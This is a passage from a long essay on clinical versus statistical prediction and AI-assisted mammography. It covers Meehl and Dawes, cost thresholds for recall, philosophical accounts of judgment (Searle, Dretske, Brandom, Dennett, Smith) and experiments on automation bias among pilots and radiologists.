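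Another study that Dawes describes is closer to the radiologist's work. Doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system, all of whom later died. The doctors recorded particular features of each biopsy and then rated how severe the disease was overall. Their overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the recorded features did. The doctors had noticed the relevant features but combined them badly. Kuncel (2013) also finds in earlier reviews that people collect information well but are less good at combining it.

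Dawes thought that no linear model could replace the expert in deciding what to look for. On this view, Polanyi's medical student, once trained to read X-rays, would still be useful for supplying the formula with good observations. That was true of a formula with eleven inputs, but it is a weaker defense of experts now, because software trained on thousands of scans can produce a score without anyone first recording the features of a patch.

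### The broken leg

Meehl himself described a case in which any sensible person would ignore a formula. Suppose an equation gives a 90 percent probability that a certain professor will go to the movies tonight, and then his doctor reports that he has just broken his leg. The equation leaves out broken legs because they are so rare, but nobody needs a study to see that the professor is now unlikely to go.

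The broken-leg example is convincing because the fact is beyond dispute and its effect is nearly certain. Neither is true of a clinician's feeling that a patient is not the type to relapse. But a radiologist sometimes does know a comparable fact that isn't in the images, such as that a surgeon operated last month on the patch the software flagged, or that a woman whose images raised no alert can feel a new lump.

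Grove and Meehl would say that statistics still apply to this case. They imagine a patient who asks what percentage of people survive an operation, and a doctor who answers that the patient is unique and shouldn't want to be a statistic. Nobody would accept that answer. They grant that choosing the right group is difficult, since a patient belongs to many groups at once and the percentages differ between them. In the professor's case, the doctor's report changes the conclusion because it moves him from the group of people who like movies to a better group for this prediction, people who can't walk.

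Grove and Meehl argue that using both a formula and one's own judgment, as many practitioners say they do, works only while the two agree. If an equation predicts that an applicant will do well in dental school and the dean's committee predicts the opposite, the school can't both admit and reject him. When the two disagree on a yes/no question, exactly one is right, so overriding the formula improves accuracy only if the expert is right in more than half of the cases she overrides. If a formula gets 80 of 100 cases right and she overrides it in ten but is right in only four of those, she corrects four errors and introduces six, and the total falls to 78.

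This is a different test from the one in the 136 studies, where experts had to predict every case on their own. An expert who did much worse than the formula on that test could still improve on its predictions by overriding it only when she knew a decisive fact it had missed, such as a broken leg. The studies therefore don't show that experts should never override a formula. Whether they should depends on how well they can tell such facts from hunches.

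The evidence suggests that experts often can't improve on a formula's predictions by overriding them. In another study that Meehl reviewed, 14 counselors predicted the grades of 543 freshmen. Counselors who knew the formula's prediction tended to be less accurate than the formula, though this result was of borderline significance. But the weaker counselors predicted as well as the good ones once they could use the formula's table. Dawes, David Faust and Meehl concluded in a 1989 review that clinicians who are free to override a formula find too many exceptions. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang found that 90 percent of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10 percent did better.

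People override formulas too often because a formula makes some mistakes that no clinician would make, and people remember those. Dawes reports that a hospital in Ann Arbor dropped Goldberg's formula for telling neurosis from psychosis because it made "obvious errors", although nobody had found a clinician who did better with the same information. Obvious errors should be compared with all the less obvious errors that clinicians make, even when they look like broken-leg cases.

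A clinic could measure how good its own overrides are. Grove and Meehl point out that checking a formula locally takes little more than a clerk to tally hits and misses over a few hundred cases, and the clerk could tally overrides too. This would take longer in cancer screening, because cancer is rare and it takes months or years to learn whether a radiologist was right to dismiss a flag and send a woman home.

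### What a missed cancer is worth

The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb give experts a different role in *Prediction Machines* (2018). They describe AI as a technology that makes prediction cheap, and define prediction as using the information one has to produce information one lacks. In their account, people still have to supply judgment, which means working out what each possible outcome is worth.

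This is a narrower sense of "judgment" than taking something to be true for reasons. A radiologist who concludes that the patch is a tumor is predicting, in these economists' terms. She judges only when she considers how bad it would be to miss a tumor or to frighten a healthy woman. The economists' claim that machines predict and people judge therefore leaves open whether a machine could take anything to be true. What Meehl called clinical judgment was mostly prediction by their definition, so his clinicians lost at a task the economists would assign to machines.

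As an invented example, suppose 10,000 women attend screening and 60 of them have cancer. The software flags 54 of the 60 and also flags 994 healthy women. Of the 1,048 women it flags, 54 have cancer, so a flagged woman has a 5.2 percent chance of having cancer.

Whether 5.2 percent is enough to recall a woman depends on how one weighs the two possible mistakes. Let a needless recall cost 1 unit and a missed cancer cost *k* units, and let *p* be the chance that she has cancer. If the clinic recalls her, it makes a mistake only if she is healthy, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × 1. If it sends her home, it makes a mistake only if she has cancer, and the expected cost is *p* × *k*. Recall is the better choice when *pk* is greater than 1 − *p*, which is the same as saying

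*p* > 1 / (1 + *k*).

If a missed cancer is 50 times as bad as a needless recall, the threshold is 1/51, or 2.0 percent, and the clinic should recall the flagged woman. If it is only 15 times as bad, the threshold rises to 1/16, or 6.3 percent, and the clinic should not recall her, even though the scan and the software are the same. The break-even value of *k* is 994 divided by 54, or about 18.4, so anyone who thinks missing one cancer is worse than 18.4 needless recalls should want the flagged women recalled.

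The formula simplifies what happens in a real clinic. It assumes that a recall always finds any cancer present and that every flagged woman has the same chance of having cancer, though some will have much higher scores than others. It also uses one *k* for everybody, but a woman whose mother died of breast cancer may set *k* far higher than a woman who had a painful biopsy last year that found no cancer.

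Even so, it shows that the contests between experts and formulas left out how much worse some mistakes are than others. Remus and Jenicke had criticized Dawes in 1978 on the grounds that a correlation ignores this. Dawes answered that most choices involve picking the best from a list, so it is enough to rank the candidates well. This is a good answer for a graduate school with a fixed number of places, but screening has no such limit, and two clinics that rank the women identically will recall different numbers of them if they disagree about *k*. When his critics raised the same point about diagnosing psychosis, Dawes replied that they had not proposed any actual weights for the mistakes. That was a fair reply to them, but a clinic has to weigh the mistakes to decide whom to recall.

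### Whose judgment is in the prediction?

The economists' division is less neat when a prediction already reflects someone's values by the time it reaches the clinic, as it often does. The clearest example is the cut-off for a flag. A company that flags every woman with more than a 2 percent chance of cancer has treated a missed cancer as 49 times as bad as a needless recall, even if nobody there thought about the number. The threshold in the Swedish mammogram experiment was set to match the software to the average radiologist, so it reproduced that radiologist's tolerance for false alarms, whatever the reasons for it.

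Values can also enter through a program's training examples. Suppose developers train it on past recall decisions instead of on which women turned out to have cancer. It will then estimate whether radiologists would have recalled a woman, which depends on their *k* as well as on her chance of cancer. Goldberg similarly fitted his models to the psychologists' conclusions instead of the diagnoses. He quotes a warning from Cronbach and Gleser that a model of judges will reproduce any misconception they share about a piece of evidence. A model would also reproduce any value the judges share.

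The values are also hard to remove afterwards. A radiologist might recall a woman who has a 3 percent chance of cancer. The radiologist may have estimated the chance correctly and consider a missed cancer 33 times as bad as a needless recall, or she may have put the chance at 6 percent and consider a missed cancer only 16 times as bad. She would make the same choice either way, so a program that learns from her choices can't separate her values from her mistakes.

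Sometimes the outcome a formula predicts is itself an opinion. In the last row of the table, the equal-weight formula was better than the admissions committee at predicting which graduate students the faculty would later rate highly. But if the faculty undervalued a certain kind of student, a formula that predicted their ratings perfectly would also score those students too low.

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb accept that a machine can learn to predict people's judgments by observing enough of their choices. In *Power and Prediction* (2022), they argue that when machines take over prediction, judgment may pass to someone other than the person who used to do both. Their paper *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (2025) distinguishes "payoff judgment", which is knowing which action to take in a given situation, from "opportunity judgment", which is noticing a chance to start or improve something.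 In their model, better tools always make opportunity judgment more valuable, but not necessarily payoff judgment. Deciding whether to recall a flagged woman is payoff judgment, so on this account better machine prediction doesn't guarantee that the radiologist will keep that part of her job.

People have deliberately tried to separate facts from values. In 1974 the Denver police wanted a new bullet that would be better at stopping an attacker, and civil liberties groups objected that it would cause worse injuries. Each side brought in ballistics experts to argue for or against particular bullets. Hammond and Adelman, whose work Dawes recounts, asked the policymakers what a bullet should achieve and asked the ballistics experts only to rate each bullet on the three resulting criteria: stopping power, risk of serious injury and risk to bystanders. The policymakers could not agree on how much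 each criterion should count, so the researchers suggested weighting them equally. The resulting choice was a bullet with more stopping power and less risk of injury than the one in use, and the city council accepted it.

The procedure worked well, but its equal weights gave harm about twice the weight of stopping power, because the ratings for serious injury and for harm to bystanders rose and fell almost exactly together. Denver's officials may have wanted that. The weights were at least written down, so a council member could have noticed the double counting and objected.

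A radiologist who sees only a flag has no such chance, because the flag already depends on a *k* that neither she nor the woman knows. If the screen showed "5.2 percent" instead, she could ask the woman how she felt about a needless biopsy and apply a *k* they had both considered.

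## What judging takes beyond a reliable response, 1980–2019

The contests between experts and formulas counted how often each was right. Such a count cannot show whether a formula takes anything to be true, because things that judge nothing can also respond reliably. An iron nail left outdoors responds fairly reliably to damp air by rusting, but nobody thinks it has a view about the weather. If the mammography software lacks whatever the nail lacks, the factual claim of the augmentation view is true, and making the software more accurate will not change that.

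### Kant's regress

Kant's argument about rules, which Polanyi had used in Manchester, is the oldest of the attempts to say what a reliable response lacks. In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Kant describes a doctor who knows many fine rules but cannot tell whether a particular patient falls under them. Similarly, a radiologist with a rule to recall every woman whose patch has an irregular edge still has to tell whether a particular edge is irregular. A further rule about edges would only give the radiologist another rule to apply.

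Lewis Carroll described a similar regress within logic in 1895. In terms of the clinic, his tortoise accepts that every patch with an irregular edge needs a recall, and that this patch has an irregular edge, but does not conclude that this patch needs a recall. Achilles asks him to accept also that if those two statements are true, then so is the conclusion. The tortoise adds this to his premises and still does not draw the conclusion. However many premises he accepts, he still has to draw the conclusion himself.

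Both regresses stop only when something responds to the case without consulting another rule. This doesn't count against computers, because they also reach a point where they respond without consulting a rule. A cook following a recipe reads it and may misread it, but a chip's circuits add two numbers without reading a rule for addition or working out whether it applies. Developers train a network by adjusting its numerical weights, often millions of them, until its scores fit the known outcomes of many scans. The network then scores a new scan without looking up any rule about irregular edges.

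A network can respond correctly to new scans, and testing shows how often it does. Correct responses to new cases therefore don't set judgment apart, though a defender of Kant might say that the talent he called judgment lies in them. The regress shows only that a judge must be able to respond without a further rule. Both the network and the nail can do that, so the difference between a judgment and a mere response must lie elsewhere.

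### The man in the room

John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) argues that computers lack understanding and that no program can supply it. Searle was writing about programs that Roger Schank's group at Yale had built to answer questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned, and he storms out without paying. The story leaves out whether he ate it, but a program with stored information about restaurants could print that he did not. Supporters claimed that such a program literally understood the story.

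Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing. He follows a rulebook in English for choosing which symbols to hand out in response to others, identifying them only by their shapes. He doesn't know that the people outside call one batch a story, another batch questions, and his responses answers. He gets so good at this that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's. He does everything a computer would do in running the program, but he doesn't understand any of the story.

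The man in the Chinese room could also run the mammography software by hand. He would get a list of numbers for the brightness of each point in a scan, and a rulebook of multiplications and additions. After years of arithmetic, he would write down the result, 87. He would have carried out the program exactly without knowing that there is a woman, let alone that she may have a tumor.

In the *systems reply*, Searle's critics at Berkeley argued that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook and his notes, and that the whole system understands Chinese even if the man doesn't. After all, no single neuron in a native speaker's brain understands Chinese either. Searle responded by imagining that the man memorizes the rulebook and does all the work in his head. The man now contains the whole system and still understands no Chinese, so Searle concluded that the system doesn't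 either.

That conclusion is doubtful, because a part of someone can do what he can't. A man's immune system can respond differently to two viruses he has never heard of. Searle adds that the part of the man that handles Chinese knows only which squiggles follow which. That is all the English speaker knows, but the dispute is about whether anything in him understands more. Searle is more convincing when he objects that the systems reply would count too many things as understanding. One can also describe a stomach as processing information, so stomachs would seem to understand things too. A defender could answer that nobody could get sensible replies to question after question out of a stomach without making them up himself. But then the defender has to explain why being able to answer questions amounts to understanding, which Searle's example was meant to cast doubt on.

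Critics at Yale proposed giving the computer a camera and limbs, so that its symbols would be connected to hamburgers and not just to other symbols. Searle notes that this *robot reply* concedes that handling symbols isn't enough. He then puts the man inside the robot. Some of the symbols the man receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands out move the legs, but he doesn't know this and understands no more than before. An X-ray machine connects the mammography software to the breast in a similar way, and the man with his list of numbers understands no more because of it. As with the systems reply, though, Searle has shown only that the *man* learns nothing from the connection.

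Searle says that our brains are machines that think, and that people might build another machine with the same causal powers, perhaps from different materials. He denies only that running a program is enough by itself for thinking. Since he does not say what the brain's causal powers are, nobody can check a new machine for them. He replies briefly to Turing's polite convention that the question is what we credit other people with when we say they have thoughts, not how we know that they have them.

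If Searle is right, we say that a thermostat perceives a change in temperature because, in his words, "our tools are extensions of our purposes". The score of 87 would likewise get its meaning entirely from the people who built the software and the people who read the screen. Polanyi had said something similar about calculating machines. Both accounts have the same weakness, since they describe the tools we have without showing that nothing else is possible.

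### Being able to be wrong

The robot reply doesn't specify what kind of connection to the world would be enough. Fred Dretske, another American philosopher, agreed with Searle about the computers of the time, but he hoped to explain belief through information rather than unspecified powers of the brain. A fuel gauge carries information about the tank, but in Dretske's view it has no beliefs, because a belief can be false, while information, as he used the word, is always true.

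He gave the example of a doorbell, whose ring normally means that someone is pressing the button. When a short circuit sets it off, the ring no longer means this, so it is not a false statement about a visitor, though an electrician could learn something about the wiring from it. A belief, however, keeps its meaning even when it is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* uses the example of the belief that today is sunny. On a rainy day it is still a belief that today is sunny, which is why it is false.

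People say that a faulty doorbell "told" them someone was there. Feser (2010), discussing Dretske, explains that we count the ring as meaning this even when the bell malfunctions, because the bell's function is to tell us that someone is pressing the button. But we gave it that function. If an electrician used the same bell to detect short circuits, a ring caused by a short circuit would be correct. Dretske therefore looked for functions that nobody had assigned. Some marine bacteria contain magnets that line up with the earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere, this guides the bacteria downward, away from surface water whose oxygen would kill them. If someone moves them to the southern hemisphere, they swim up toward the oxygen, and one might say that the magnets have misled them.

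Even so, it is hard to say what the mistake is. Perhaps the magnets indicate only the direction of the field, in which case they were accurate and the bacteria were unlucky. Dretske came to think that learning could settle such questions. If an animal learns to act on an internal state because that state has occurred along with food, for example, then the animal's own past gives the state the function of indicating food. He accepted that this could also happen in something people had built, though not as soon as it was built.

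Training gives a network this kind of history. Suppose that, early in training, part of the network happens to respond to star-shaped edges. Tumors often have such edges, so responding to them lowers the error, and training strengthens the link between that part and the final score. The network then has the link *because* star-shaped edges went along with cancer. This is very close to what Dretske required, and a fuel gauge has no such history.

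The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that no clear line separates an animal's learning period, when a state is still acquiring its meaning, from the later period when the state can be wrong. Much medical software does have such a line, because the company fixes the weights before it sells the product. But fixing the weights also prevents the software from responding to its errors. If it flags a fold of skin and the biopsy finds nothing, it has made an error by the standard of its training, but its weights don't change.

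The developers also chose that standard. Flagging the fold of skin was a mistake if they trained the network on biopsy results, but it may have been correct if they trained it on past recall decisions. Training also doesn't always pick out what the developers had in mind. Suppose most cancers in the training set came from one hospital, whose machine prints a small letter in the corner of each image. The network might have learned to respond to the letter, and there may be no fact about whether it was "trying" to find tumors or letters.

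So training gives a system a standard of error that explains why it works as it does, but the standard comes from other people, and the system stops using it once training ends. A radiologist also got her standards from other people, but she keeps using them after her training. She can even judge her teachers by them, as when she decides that they worried too much about a certain kind of shadow. A machine that kept learning from biopsy results would be more like her than the one in the clinic is.

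### What the parrot doesn't know

Robert Brandom's *Semantic Inferentialism and Logical Expressivism* starts with things that respond very reliably. A thermostat turns on the furnace when the temperature drops to 60 degrees. A trained parrot says "That's red" when it sees something red. A person looking at the same thing says the same words, perhaps just as automatically. Brandom thinks that calling the person aware and the parrot unaware explains nothing until one says what the awareness consists of.

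He answers, following the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, that the person knows what follows from what. Something red is colored and not green, and something scarlet is red. The parrot treats none of these claims as bearing on the others. Having a concept means being able to connect it to others, so nobody can have just one concept.

This account explains expert intuition well. A radiologist may see at a glance that a patch is a tumor without knowing which features led her to that conclusion. On Brandom's view she can still be judging, because she knows that if the patch is a tumor, it isn't a fold of skin, it probably won't vanish when a technician repositions the breast, and the woman needs treatment. She has to be able to reason from her conclusion and recognize what would count against it, even if she didn't reason her way to it.

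Making a claim also has a moral side. Brandom (2018) says that the speaker commits herself to what she claims and becomes responsible for it. Others may ask what entitles her to the claim, or point out that it is incompatible with something else she said. Frege's actor, who speaks his lines without asserting them, makes no such commitment.

A critic can reply that computers have always been good at inference. In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford built MYCIN, a program that suggested treatments for serious infections by chaining together several hundred if-then rules. When it requested a fact, a doctor could ask why, and it would display the rule it was applying. MYCIN had no rules about hospitals or pain, or about most of what follows from a patient's being ill. But this looks like a shortage of rules, and its builders could have kept adding them. If Brandom's test is mastery of inferences,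 machines may pass it by degrees.

Commitment is harder to add. Brandom thinks of it as a social standing that people have because they hold one another to what they say. This doesn't require neurons, so it doesn't rule machines out, but there must be some point in holding the machine to its claims. There is little point in doing so with the mammography software, because it produces only a score. It makes no other claims that could conflict with the score, so nobody can catch it in a contradiction or ask it to give up a claim.

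### Dennett's chess computer

Searle and Dretske both assume that there is a fact about whether a machine really believes something, beyond how it behaves. *Functionalists* define mental states by their causal roles, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* explains, so for them this fact doesn't depend on what the machine is made of. The belief that it is raining, for example, is roughly the state that rain on the window tends to cause, and that makes someone who wants to stay dry take an umbrella. Anything with a state that plays this role believes that it is raining, whether it has neurons or transistors.

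In a 1971 paper, the philosopher Daniel Dennett asked how someone playing against a chess computer could predict its next move. One way is to trace the physics of its circuits, but that would take far too long. Another is to study the program's design, but a good program is too complicated for that. The practical way is to suppose that the computer wants to win, knows the rules and can see where the pieces are, and then work out what it ought to do. If its queen is under attack, it will probably save the queen. Dennett called this approach the *intentional stance*. He later argued that anything whose behavior we can predict well this way, across a wide range of situations, is a believer in the full sense, and that there is no deeper fact about belief to look for.

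This doesn't make everything a believer. We could correctly predict that a lectern won't move by saying that it wants to stay where it is and believes it is in the best possible place. But we could already predict that without giving it any beliefs, so the stance adds nothing.

Searle's side answers that the chess computer's goals are really its makers' goals. Dennett replies with a soft-drink machine that accepts American quarters. When someone ships it to Panama, it accepts Panamanian coins of the same size and weight, and the bottling company keeps it for that purpose. Nothing inside the machine has changed, but accepting a Panamanian coin, once a mistake, is now correct, and accepting an American quarter is now a mistake. Everyone agrees that what the machine's state means depends on what people use it for. Dennett thinks the same is true of us, with natural selection in place of the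 bottling company. He argues that if meaning that comes from a designer isn't real meaning, then ours isn't real either, because evolution, which has no purposes, designed our brains.

This is a good reply to anyone who says that a machine cannot judge because somebody built it, but it is less convincing as a proof that there is no further fact to find. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a list of every sensible conversation of a certain length and looks up its replies. Assuming that the machine meant what it said would predict its replies as well as a clever person's, but few people would say that it was thinking. Dennett answered such cases by pointing out that the list would be too large to exist. A functionalist can answer more simply that looking up a reply is a different process from working one out, even when the words are the same. But this means that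 how a result is produced matters as well as how good it is.

Suppose the radiologist takes the intentional stance toward the mammography software and assumes it believes the patch is a tumor. She should then expect it to change its mind when she learns that a surgeon operated on that spot last month, but it has no way to take in the news. She will predict its output better by treating it as a device that gives high scores to images resembling past cancers. By Dennett's test, then, the chess computer has a fair claim to judge its positions, but the mammography software has almost no claim to judge the scan. A machine that did much more with what it found could have a stronger claim.

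### Smith on reckoning and judgment

In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Brian Cantwell Smith, a computer scientist and philosopher at the University of Toronto, made the fullest attempt to say what judging takes beyond a reliable response. He expected computing to matter as much as the Scientific Revolution had. He called what computers do superbly *reckoning*, but thought none of them had begun to exercise *judgment*. By this he meant much more than taking something to be true for reasons. He defined judgment as "dispassionate deliberative thought, grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action", and added that it must suit the situation.

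Smith starts from the idea that the world does not come divided into objects. Someone counting the islands in a bay has to decide whether a rock that shows only at low tide is one, and the answer depends on whether she is drawing a chart or looking for somewhere to camp. He calls dividing the world up in this way *registering* it. Early AI researchers left this out by giving their programs ready-made symbols for things like islands and hamburgers. Smith thought trained networks do much better, since they work with a mass of fine detail below the level of such concepts. In *What's Still Lacking in Artificial Intelligence*, a short Scientific American essay on the same theme, he grants that a network might capture a tumor's density, contrast and shape where an older program would have recorded only "lung cancer".

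Smith thinks both kinds of program still only reckon, because they work on representations and have no grasp of what the representations are about. Drossbucket's *Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again*, a review of the book, quotes his example of a computer told to copy a file to a USB stick. Just before it does so, a trickster swaps the stick for another. The computer copies the file to the wrong stick without noticing, and Smith's complaint is that it has no means of distinguishing the intended stick from whatever is in the slot.

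Similarly, suppose a clerk in a clinic attaches one woman's images to another woman's record. The software scores the images correctly, but the score goes to the wrong person. The radiologist remembers that the patient named on the record had surgery two years ago, sees no scar on the scan, and begins to suspect that the images are of someone else. The radiologist was thinking about the patient all along and using the images only to learn about her.

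Programmers could prevent this by having the software compare each scan with the patient's earlier ones, but Smith would say that this catches only the mix-up they had thought of. If his coffee cup seemed to leap two inches into the air, he would not believe it. He would suspect that he had blinked, or that someone had jostled the desk. Because impossible things don't happen, he would take the appearance as evidence that he had misunderstood something, and try to find out what. Smith calls this *deferring* to the world, which means giving up one's picture of the world when it doesn't match the world itself. Sometimes one has to give up the categories as well. A child left in charge of a younger one may say after a disaster, "But I did everything you said!" An adult is supposed to see that the instructions left something out.

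Smith's last requirement is that the system must care. Melanie Mitchell's *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI* quotes him as writing that the difference between right and wrong has to matter *to* the system, and that the systems we build represent the world in ways that matter only to us: "They don't give a damn." A system must also take itself to be something that knows, and so could be mistaken. Smith did not restrict these requirements to human beings, but he saw no research heading toward them. Mitchell, a computer scientist and friend of his, wrote after his death that there was still no such research.

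Smith's book makes Searle's complaint more useful by describing things one could look for, such as whether a system stops when the scar is missing. Searle could only point to unnamed powers of the brain. Smith also asks for more than Dretske did, because he requires a judge to notice and repair her errors, not just to be subject to a standard that makes them errors.

The requirement that a system must care is the weakest part of Smith's account. A radiologist may not care at all about the woman whose scan she is reading and still judge, in the ordinary sense, that a patch is a tumor, for good reasons that she could give. Smith would have to say either that she is drawing on a general concern for the truth or that this is not judgment in his sense. The Drossbucket review points to a likely source of the problem. Smith uses "judgment" both for the ability to take an object as an object and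 for what people mean when they say that someone "lacks judgment", which involves wisdom and even virtue. A machine could be far from wise and still take a patch to be a tumor.

### How much of human work is judgment

Smith was terrified that people would use reckoning systems where a situation needs judgment, and that, out of admiration for reckoning, they would come to expect less than judgment from one another. Moser (2021) has a similar worry about business schools and management, where people may believe that they control the algorithms while reckoning replaces judgment and changes morality, perhaps permanently. Smith advised that, until machines are genuinely intelligent, people should use them only if they are ready to take responsibility for every category, inference and piece of data the machines rely on.

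Zeynep Pamuk, a political theorist, agreed in a 2023 review essay that Smith's ideal is attractive, but she doubted that it could guide decisions about when to use AI. The standard is very demanding even for people, as Smith admitted. If people often fall short of it, their capacity for judgment is a weak reason to always keep a person involved. We would also need to know how often and how well people exercise that capacity, and whether their failures do more damage than a machine's. She thought good enough reckoning might keep us safe even if the machine had no commitment to our survival.

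Pamuk also pointed out that Smith never explains how to tell tasks that need judgment from those that need only reckoning. People have changed their minds about this before. In the eighteenth century, feats of mental arithmetic were a mark of genius, and people began to call calculation mindless once machines could do it. Philosophers may also disagree about the distinction. A utilitarian, who thinks that the right act is the one with the best consequences, could regard even a moral decision as a very hard calculation and welcome a machine that did it well. Pamuk suggested that political decisions might call for judgment and purely technical ones for reckoning. This doesn't help much with screening, because the choice of threshold looks technical but depends on how many healthy women a clinic is willing to frighten to find one more cancer.

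She acknowledged a weakness in her own position. Comparing the errors of people and machines and adding up the consequences is itself reckoning, and she wondered whether she had fallen into the habit that Smith feared. But a clinic has to decide whether to use the software, and it can hardly do so responsibly without asking how many cancers each arrangement would miss.

Much routine human work would fail Smith's test if one applied it to each decision separately. In one study Meehl reviewed, the clerk who predicted freshmen's grades from two numbers was reckoning, and so is a loan officer who adds up points on a form. A radiologist who has read a long run of normal scans may pass the next one without deliberate thought, let alone thought grounded in ethical commitment. Many more of these decisions would meet Brandom's weaker standard, that one could give reasons and follow up the consequences,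 but the clerk's probably would not.

The best defense of Smith is to apply the test to people rather than to single decisions. The radiologist reads most scans by habit, but she can stop when something is badly wrong, as when the scar is missing. The software, left to itself, will carry on. On this view, her judgment is an ability that she seldom visibly uses but that matters a great deal on a few days. That is a real difference between her and the software, and we can recognize it without settling what understanding is. But the ability helps patients only if she uses it when they need it. A radiologist who could notice the missing scar, but passes the scan because the screen showed no alert, protects that patient no more than the software does.

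## How people use machine advice, from the 1990s to now

In the 1990s, psychologists studying pilots described the mistake made by the radiologist who passes a scan because the screen showed no alert. A pilot with a warning system may stop watching the gauges and miss a problem when the system gives no warning, or may act on a warning that the gauges contradict. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's output, or to rely on the lack of an alert, despite contrary evidence one has or could get. If people are strongly prone to it, few may manage to follow the augmentation view's advice to treat outputs as information, even if that advice is good.

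### The flight simulator

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people's errors in a simulated flight with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft and recommended actions. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes in detail what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty students each completed eight flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed certain points on a map, and pressed other buttons when a gauge went into the red. Half also had an automated aid that announced these events and displayed what to do.

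The researchers told the students that the aid might be wrong but that the map and gauges were always accurate. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events, and for another six it displayed an instruction that the map or gauges contradicted.

An *error of omission* is missing a problem because the machine did not announce it. The students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for the students without it. An *error of commission* is following a machine's wrong instruction despite other evidence. The students with the aid did this an average of 3.92 times out of six, and nearly a quarter did it every time, although the correct reading was on the same screen.

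The students underestimated the aid, guessing on average that it announced 81 percent of events when it actually announced 94 percent. But those who felt that it had taken over responsibility for the map and gauges made more errors of both kinds.

Even so, the students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the others, because the aid helped with the 88 events it handled correctly. A machine can therefore improve people's overall results and still cause some mistakes.

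Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) distinguish two kinds of automation bias in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*. In *weak* automation bias, the user never looks at the evidence against the machine. In *strong* automation bias, the user sees the evidence and follows the machine anyway. They recount an earlier simulator study in which an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Three quarters of the pilots using it did so, compared with a quarter of those using a traditional checklist. A pilot who never looked at the engine readings needs a reason to look, but that won't help one who looked and trusted the checklist more.

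### When the suggestion is wrong

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar test on 27 radiologists. They each read 50 mammograms and rated them on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. They saw a suggested rating next to each mammogram, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists some reason to trust the system. Twelve of the remaining 40 were wrong.

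When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience chose the right category about 80 percent of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists were right 20 percent of the time, moderately experienced ones 25 percent, and very experienced ones 46 percent.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, points out that real products make far fewer mistakes than twelve in 40, and that no patient's care depended on these readings. Every mammogram also had a suggestion next to it, so the experiment doesn't show how many of the twelve mammograms the radiologists would have rated correctly without one.

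The radiologists' drop in accuracy on the twelve mammograms with wrong suggestions does not show that they were irrational, because anyone who gives a good adviser some weight will do worse when the adviser is wrong. This defense does not apply to Skitka's students, who knew that their gauges were always right. The radiologists could check the suggestion only against the image, which can be ambiguous. But the drop was very large, and readers who could rate mammograms well had the evidence in front of them.

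Doctors also follow wrong advice from people. Sánchez describes an experiment in which doctors received the same incorrect advice, attributed to either an AI system or a human expert. It reduced their accuracy about equally in both cases. They seem to have treated the machine's output much as they would a colleague's opinion.

Errors of omission happen in radiology too. Ten readers from the British breast-screening service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers the software missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers a reader finds) fell from 71 percent without the software to 39 percent with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the readers also looked at these cancers less often and for less time when they used the software. The study was small and used an unusually large share of cases that the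 software got wrong. But it shows a limit of Polanyi's comparison with the blind man's stick, which leads the man's attention to the curb, because software that marks some places can lead a reader's attention away from all the others.

### Too little weight

The largest of these experiments with radiologists found nearly the opposite problem. For *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026, first version 2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays. Sometimes the radiologists saw only the X-ray, and sometimes they also saw the software's probabilities for various diseases, the patient's clinical history, or both. The history included vital signs, laboratory results and the treating doctor's reasons for ordering the X-ray, none of which the software had. Most of these diseases have no definitive test, so the researchers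 compared the radiologists' answers with the combined opinion of five experienced specialists.

The software predicted more accurately than 78 percent of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve the radiologists' diagnoses on average, while seeing the clinical history did. The radiologists' own estimates moved toward the software's predictions, so they had not ignored it. Their diagnoses improved when the predictions they saw were very confident and got worse when the predictions were uncertain.

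Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. The first is *automation neglect*, giving the machine's prediction less weight than it deserves. This alone could not have made anyone worse, because a radiologist who moves only part of the way toward a good prediction still gains from it. The second is treating the prediction as independent of her own reading, although both came partly from the same X-ray. This can do harm because she counts the same evidence twice.

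These findings are compatible with those of Dratsch and colleagues, because a radiologist can give good predictions too little weight on average and still move toward a bad one. Also, one experiment used categories and the other used probabilities, which people may treat differently. Jovchevski and colleagues mention research on *algorithm aversion*, in which people stop using an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even though it does better than they do. People can therefore trust machines too little as well as too much.

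### One opinion or two

The invented screening figures show why independence matters. Of the 1,048 women the software flagged, 54, or 5.2 percent, had cancer. Suppose a radiologist reads the flagged scans without knowing about the flags, and marks 80 percent of the women who have cancer and 10 percent of those who don't. She marks about 43 women with cancer and 99 without, so a woman she marks has a 30 percent chance of having cancer.

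The same result follows from the odds. Before her reading, the odds of cancer are 54 to 994. Multiplying by eight gives 432 to 994, which is a probability of 432 / (432 + 994), or about 30 percent. At that probability, a clinic should recall the woman even if it considers a missed cancer only three times as bad as a needless recall.

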